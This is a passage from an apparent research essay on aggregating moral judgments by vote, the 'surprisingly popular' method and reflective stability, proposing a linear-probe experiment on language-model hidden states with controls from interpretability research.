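When the theorem is applied to a particular result with p = 0.6, each vote for "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act was wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5, so only the margin matters. The nursing-home vote has a margin of 20, which turns starting odds of 1 to 1 into 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Hardly anyone would feel that certain when 40 people in 100 disagree.

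Much of that certainty comes from treating the votes as independent. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, a standard approximation for the number of independent votes that n votes are worth is

n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)).

For 100 voters this gives about nine independent votes. A 60 to 40 split among nine votes is a margin of roughly two, and the odds fall to about 2 to 1. However many people vote, they count for no more than ten independent voters. Forum members can read each other's comments, and even people who never communicate may share an upbringing that leads them to the same mistake.

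Independence also conflicts with some kinds of reflection. Rawls tests principles by open discussion, and the people in Yudkowsky's proposal develop together. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports findings that crowds perform worse when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated. A good discussion may make each vote better informed, but a hundred votes for the same answer will then provide less independent evidence.

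The assumption that p is above one half is harder still to check. If p is 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time. A researcher can measure p on questions with an answer key, but on moral questions people would first have to establish the right answers. Personal quirks may tend to cancel out across many judges and cases, as Rawls thought individual predilections would, but a prejudice that most judges share will not.

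### Answers that are more popular than expected

A majority can be wrong even about simple facts. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city. A minority say no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

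A model of two questions illustrates this. One is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it is not, and the other is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the Philadelphia model, 67% of people would say yes if the city were not the capital, and 95% would if it were. People know these percentages but not which situation is real. A "yes" voter who is 67% confident that Philadelphia is the capital therefore predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or about 86%, of people will say yes. The Columbia model works the same way, with 67% saying yes if the city is the capital and 17% if it isn't.

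| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share that "yes" voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share that "no" voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but different right answers, and only the predictions distinguish them. On 490 real items, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge questions.

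The items also included prices of artworks, which show how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and Prelec and colleagues explain that a vote counts this shared information once for every voter.

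None of the items was a moral question, but the method could detect some moral verdicts that rest on missed facts. In a simplified version of the car story, suppose all 60 people who say "wrong" missed the line about the brakes and expect 90% of readers to agree with them. The other 40 read the line, realise it is easy to miss, and predict that 70% will say "wrong". The average prediction is 82%, well above the actual 60%, so "not wrong" is surprisingly popular. That is also the verdict most readers would give after rereading. But if the 40 assume that everybody saw the line and predict 10%, the average falls to 58% and the method selects "wrong". The method works only if the better-informed minority know that others lack their information.

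In the nursing-home case, suppose that those who condemn the son expect 75% of people to condemn him, and the others expect 55%. The average prediction is 67%, so "not wrong" is again surprisingly popular. But neither group knows a fact that the other doesn't, so the result shows only that people overestimate how common the majority view is.

The model is hard to transfer to moral questions because it requires people to compare the vote in the real situation with the vote if the other answer were correct. Both are easy to imagine in the Philadelphia example. But most philosophers hold that two acts can't differ in rightness unless they also differ in some other way, so there is no possible situation in which the son's story is exactly the same but the moral answer is different. A researcher could avoid this problem by asking what most readers would say after checking the facts and hearing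 both sides. An experiment could answer that question, but the result would describe people's reflective judgments and would not establish whether the son did wrong.

### Lasting disagreement and the single right answer

J. L. Mackie thought that persistent disagreement counts against objective moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he started from the great variety of moral views and the unusual difficulty of resolving moral disputes. He argued in 1977 that the best explanation is that moral judgments "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life". If two cultures disagree about monogamy, each probably approves of the arrangement it lives by. Mackie found this more plausible than the idea that one culture has better access to a moral fact. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory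 Spring 2019* put the contrast crudely, claiming that all cultures agree on physics and mathematics but continue to disagree about ethics.

Mackie's argument concerns the best explanation of disagreement, so the causes of a split matter. The car case does not support his argument, because a missed line explains the votes. The nursing-home case might, but a split among members of one English-speaking forum is weak evidence about different ways of life.

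Derek Parfit answered in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, had reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. Disagreement under present conditions doesn't refute this claim. The two camps over the nursing home, for example, had spent only an evening hearing the other side, which falls far short of Parfit's conditions. But a defender can blame any remaining disagreement on some undiscovered distortion, so the claim is testable only if its defenders specify the distortions before they know who disagrees, just as Rawls defined competence without mentioning verdicts.

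Parfit's view didn't require people to agree on everything. In *Responses* (2017), he repeats that some normative questions are indeterminate and have no answer. If the question of the son's duty is one of these, people could disagree about it permanently even if other normative questions have right answers.

Parfit's grounds for optimism about moral agreement changed over time. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* quotes the end of his earlier book *Reasons and Persons*, where he called non-religious ethics a very young subject and thought it reasonable to have high hopes for agreement. In 2011 he argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics already agree on which acts are wrong. Critics doubt that he interpreted those traditions correctly. Even people who accept the same principles could disagree about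 how much a parent's desertion matters.

That disagreement may come down to people's most basic concerns, and philosophers dispute whether these are open to rational criticism. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge in what they want. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he thinks the earlier book's account of how basic desires can be rationally criticised is mistaken, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If no such account succeeds, both camps could be fully informed and consistent and still disagree.

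Agreement after reflection is also hard to interpret. Firth holds that agreement among ideal observers makes a verdict right. Parfit would treat agreement as evidence of a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Mackie could explain it as the result of a shared way of life. An experiment on reflective stability can't show which of these views is right, since all three are compatible with the same results.

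### Predicting verdicts and reasoning about cases

A different objection applies even if moral questions have right answers. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting human verdicts, including those on r/AmItheAsshole, is not moral reasoning. It compares this to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A system that did this perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger, without having any mathematical competence.

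The comparison fits a probe trained on forum votes, which would learn the readers' oversights along with their values. What the probe should learn instead is less clear, because ethics has nothing comparable to mathematical proof for settling disputes. Rawls compared ethics to inductive logic, where people start from the judgments they make about evidence and look for principles that explain and sometimes correct them. He treated verdicts as data for moral reasoning, provided that people made them under good conditions.

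Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information is needed. They had 590 people compare answers from six language models from 2024 and early 2025 with answers written by non-philosophers. On scenarios from earlier studies, every model did at least as well as the non-philosophers on all five abilities. On new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than the non-philosophers at noticing those features.

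This method also relies on popular opinion, because the scores in the first experiment depend on which answers ordinary readers preferred. On average, 72% of them chose the same answer. But the five abilities identify where voters can go wrong, while the forum's vote counts record only the overall judgment. Someone who overlooks the warning about the brakes fails to notice a relevant feature, whereas the two sides in the nursing home case notice the same features and weigh them differently.

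## A probe test that separates vote share from reflective stability

An experiment could distinguish people who missed the warning about the brakes from those who read it and still condemned the seller, which is impossible from vote counts alone. It could also test whether a language model's hidden states carry information about which verdicts people would keep. Searches found no study that has done this, so the design below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used for other purposes.

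For each case, p0 is the vote share for "wrong" after one reading, and p1 is the share after reflection. In the car story, p0 is 60% and p1 might be 15%, while in the nursing-home story both are 60%. The aim is to find out whether a probe can distinguish such cases even though they have the same p0.

### Collecting the two vote shares

The closest existing data are in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), a study of whether models treat demographic groups fairly. Three annotators chose an action in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, first from the text alone and then after reading the consequences of each option. This gives vote shares before and after reflection, but a share from three people has a standard error of up to 0.29. Reading a list of consequences is also a narrow kind of reflection. The list might describe how the father will live without care, but not why his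 desertion could matter.

Deliberative polls offer a fuller procedure. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed them at Stanford in the 1980s, and substantial net changes in average opinion are not uncommon. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three such polls and acknowledges that one had no control group, so the changes in opinion could come partly from surveying the same people twice. In another, disagreement grew on 9% of the questions.

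The proposed test therefore needs a control group. Fifty people judge each case and are randomly split into two groups of 25. A week later, the control group judges the story again after an unrelated task, which gives a second vote share, c, without reflection. The other group answers questions about the facts, sees which lines they got wrong, and votes. They then read the best arguments for both sides and vote privately some days later, which gives p1. In the car story, the vote share would fall at the fact-checking stage, before anyone had read an argument.

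*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows the value of a vote between stages. Participants gave their opinions at the start, after reflection and after a group discussion. By the end, opinions had moved about as far with an AI guide (0.73 points) as in the two comparison groups (0.76 and 0.79), but people with the guide had reconsidered more during reflection. The paper warns that the AI could cause such a shift by steering people. To reduce that risk, people from both camps should write the arguments for the moral cases, and everyone should read the same text.

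The control group also provides the measure of within-person instability. The researcher then keeps all cases with similar p0, say between 50% and 70%, regardless of their p1 or instability. Keeping only those with the largest and smallest changes would inflate the correlations.

### Predicting p1 on new topics

One linear probe learns to predict p0 from the hidden state at one layer, and another learns to predict p1, both with the soft-label loss. Suppose there are 200 cases on 20 topics, such as family care, private sales and broken promises. The probes train on 19 topics and predict the cases in the remaining one. This repeats with each topic held out in turn, so every case gets a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on its topic. The researcher must also choose the layer and the penalty on large weights without using data from the held-out topic.

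The key result is how much the p1 probe adds to p0 in predicting p1. A partial correlation measures this by subtracting the part that p0 predicts from both the probe's output and p1, then correlating what remains.

Holding out whole topics matters because a probe can succeed on topics it was trained on and fail on others. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained probes to distinguish moral questions that appeal to a rule from those that appeal to outcomes, leaving out one of four sources of scenarios at a time. Accuracy on the left-out source was between 90% and 100% for three sources but 52% for the fourth, where both kinds of question began with almost the same words. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transfer unevenly between datasets.

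The p0 probe is a check on the procedure. There are only about 190 training cases and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, so a probe might fail simply for lack of data. If the procedure can't predict p0 on new topics, a failure to predict p1 means very little.

### How many people and how many cases

A vote share s from n people has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is largest when s is one half. With 25 people, the standard error can be up to 0.10, so a measured share of 60% could easily come from a true share of 50%. A correlation near zero across m cases has a standard error of about 1/√(m − 1), or 0.07 for 200 cases.

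Noise in the votes also shrinks the correlation that a researcher can observe. If V is the variance of the true p1 between cases and E is the error variance of the measured p1, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + E)).

Suppose the true p1 varies between matched cases with a standard deviation of 0.15, so V is 0.0225. With 25 people per case, E is about 0.01 and the square root of V/(V + E) is 0.83. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.25. The table shows four ways to allocate 5,000 post-reflection votes.

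| Cases | People per case | Standard error of p1 | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.30 | Standard error of the correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 625 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 4.8 |

Using 625 cases with eight people each, instead of 200 cases with 25 each, would make the correlation easier to detect. But eight votes per case are too few to match cases on p0, and someone would have to write balanced arguments for all 625. With 200 cases and 25 people per case, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.24, and it would often miss a weaker one. This estimate is optimistic because cases on the same topic resemble each other. If the 200 cases carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error of the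 correlation rises to 0.10.

Asking the same people twice gives a more precise estimate of the change in vote share. If 20% of them change their answer without a reason, as on the contested kidney pairs, the estimate from 25 people has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.14 if 25 new people answer in the second round.

Errors in p0 are more serious, because they can produce a positive result when reflection has changed nothing. Cases with a measured p0 of 60% still differ in their true initial shares. A probe that picks up some of those differences from the text will help predict any later vote better than the measured p0 alone. Suppose true initial shares have a standard deviation of 0.15, 25 people supply p0, 25 new people supply p1, and reflection has no effect. A probe whose output correlates at 0.5 with the true initial share would have a partial correlation of about 0.20 with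 p1, controlling for p0, which is nearly three standard errors from zero.

The control group guards against this mistake. If the probe's output is only a better estimate of initial opinion, it will predict c as well as it predicts p1. The output is evidence about reflection only if its partial correlation with p1 is clearly higher than with c.

### Random labels, word counts and other controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced random labels as a way to detect memorising. They gave each English word one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much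 weaker evidence about the language model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model, so this accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone.

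Stories also don't recur as words do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a version of the control that assigns random labels to whole inputs. A probe trained on such labels should score at chance on new stories. A higher score would suggest a leak, such as two versions of the same post appearing in both the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar check on artificial sequences, with ten shuffles of the labels across three training runs, in which the control probes stayed at the baseline.

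The most useful shuffle for the moral test swaps p1 only between cases with nearly the same p0. This preserves the relation between the two vote shares and breaks only the link between the story and the effect of reflection. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times would show how large a gain arises by chance.

A text-only baseline tests whether the probe relies on superficial wording, which a shuffle can't reveal. Shi's probe scored 100% on the benchmark's own test questions, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the word counter fell to 50% and the probe to 59%, while a hand-made list of keywords reached 75%. The probe got 19 questions right, and guessing would get 16 on average, so its score is weak evidence that it had found anything beyond wording.

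Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, got a clearer result on a non-moral question, which kind of tool a request calls for. They kept all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split. Their probes also beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points on 220 requests they wrote with misleading cues. Moral stories with similarly misleading cues could include a long story about a car sale in which no reader overlooks the warning, and a nursing-home story in which most readers miss that the father did send money.

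Four other controls deal with specific alternative explanations:

- Paraphrases should barely change the probe's output, a check that Xu and colleagues' ethics probes failed. People should vote on some of the paraphrases too, because a new wording can change their verdicts.
- Cases should be matched on difficulty, including length, the position of the key fact and readers' scores on factual questions. Otherwise a probe could predict p1 by detecting long stories, which readers often misread.
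- Some stories should be new. A model may have seen a forum post together with a comment that points out the missed line, and its hidden states could then reflect the thread instead of the story.
- The researcher should add a question after each story, asking either what most people would say or what they would say after checking the facts and hearing both sides. A p1 probe trained with the second question should do better if the model represents the difference.

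The last control's result needs careful interpretation, because asking about a property doesn't guarantee that a probe finds it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied several labelling methods to political statements from a fact-checking website. These methods had no labels for the task itself. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, all but one kind of method still produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

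### Opinions of people in the story

A researcher might hope to avoid votes altogether by using a method that finds a model's own judgment without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced such a method, contrast-consistent search. It completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no" and trains a probe on the two hidden states to minimise

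[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of opposite answers should. The second term is small when the probe is confident.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that these conditions don't identify knowledge. A probe for any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them. For example, if h is 1 when the story mentions a car and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, so the loss can't favour a probe for the right answer over this one.

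In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. Unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may not have tracked an opinion at all, and could have detected whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, Alice had earlier given wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies.

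Later work makes it more plausible that models represent characters' opinions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism that links each character in a story to an object and its state, and retrieves that link when the model is asked what the character believes. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's assertion in a dialogue shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true. Unsupervised methods also fail when the desired concept isn't prominent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), one such method did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun.

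Probes trained with labels seem less vulnerable. Farquhar and colleagues found that they worked well in all the experiments. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on labelled statements and had models play historical figures such as Darwin. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in character raised the probes' scores for falsehoods the person would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Prompting the model to play the character also changed its answers much more than its hidden states. These results count somewhat against the hypothesis in *Persona Perspectives* that a contested claim will register as true or untrue depending on the persona, although Sturgeon and colleagues tested factual claims, not moral ones.

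Labels don't remove the problem for moral stories, because forum posts often include lines such as "my sister says I'm heartless". If those lines often match the verdicts, a probe trained on vote shares will learn to use them. To test for this, the researcher can add a relative's opinion to each test story, randomly chosen to be for or against the author, and have people vote on the new versions. The probe's output should not change more than the vote shares do.

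### When to call a direction moral

Even a probe that passes these controls may have detected something broader than morality. Liga and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on this, from 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs of short phrases, and 227 pairs met standards fixed in advance. Eighty of these pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved a non-moral norm, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party, and 40 only described better and worse things. Each phrase appeared with the ending "is morally" and with "is" alone. The score was the probability of 14 favourable words minus that of 14 unfavourable ones.

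The researchers looked for the attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that produce the verdict. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved. Ten heads per model had stood out in an earlier search on other moral pairs. For the new pairs, the researchers divided these heads' share of the total effect in moral judgments by their share in judgments by other norms. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

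When the prompt ended in "morally", disabling the ten heads removed 23% of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on pairs with other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Without the word "morally", the heads mattered just as much for winning or losing a raffle, which involves nobody's conduct. The heads seem to contribute to judgments about anything good or bad that involves a person. However, when the models chose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only six or seven of the 14 models.

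Liga and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. In one small Llama model, 91 features had appeared to be moral. They swapped the last word of the prompts to see what these features responded to.

| Content of the phrase | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
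| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | original neutral ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

The features responded mainly to the word "morally". This held for all 14 lists that the researchers tested, which covered seven of the models. When the prompt ended in "morally", the apparently moral features were 70 to 99% as active on merely descriptive phrases as on moral ones. But the lists captured little of the difference between the better and worse phrases, so the hidden states could contain moral information that doesn't appear in these features.

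Liga and colleagues wrote 23 pairs that differ only in who bears the harm, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time. A classifier identified the relevant norm in 83% of cases from the output of the ten important attention heads, but it did equally well with ten random heads, so a probe can succeed on components that matter little to the verdict.

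Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found more support for moral directions. They computed directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, using breaches of social convention as a comparison. Adding these directions to the hidden states shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways. The two studies are compatible if moral content has its own directions but the verdict comes from processes that aren't specific to morality. However, a shift in moral answers is weak evidence that a direction is specific to morality, because in all 14 of Liga and colleagues' models, a direction computed only from pairs with other norms also shifted moral judgments.

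A researcher should therefore call a direction moral only if it distinguishes moral cases from other norms in the same wording and works without the word "morally". To claim that the direction contributes to moral verdicts, the researcher must also show that removing it weakens those verdicts more than it weakens other judgments.

The test of p1 needs a similar comparison. The researcher could collect both vote shares for disputes about manners or prudence, such as whether a guest should have brought wine or a traveller should have bought insurance. If the probe trained on moral cases also predicts p1 there, it has probably found a useful but general sign of unsettled opinions or overlooked facts, rather than a moral direction.

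### What each result would show

| Result on held-out topics | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The probes predict neither p0 nor p1 | The data or the probes are inadequate, so the test is inconclusive |
| The probes predict p0, but add nothing to it for p1 | The probes capture initial opinion, and any information about reflection is too weak to detect |
| The p1 probe adds as much for c as for p1 | The probe estimates initial opinion better than the measured p0 does |
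| The p1 probe adds more for p1, but a text-only baseline does equally well | Wording or length is enough to predict the effect of reflection |
| The p1 probe adds more for p1 and passes the controls | The hidden states carry information about how reflection changes the vote |

A probe could also predict within-person instability without predicting p1. Such a probe would identify the cases on which people waver, but not how people would vote after reflection.

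If the probe succeeds, the stages of the experiment would help show what it detects. If it predicts only the change after fact-checking, it detects stories that people misread, like the car sale. Predicting the change after people read the arguments would be more relevant to moral disagreement. If it works with one set of arguments but fails with arguments written by different people, it has learned the effect of those particular texts.

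Even the best result would concern only what this group of people concludes after this kind of reflection. If they still share a prejudice afterwards, a probe that predicts p1 correctly will reproduce it.
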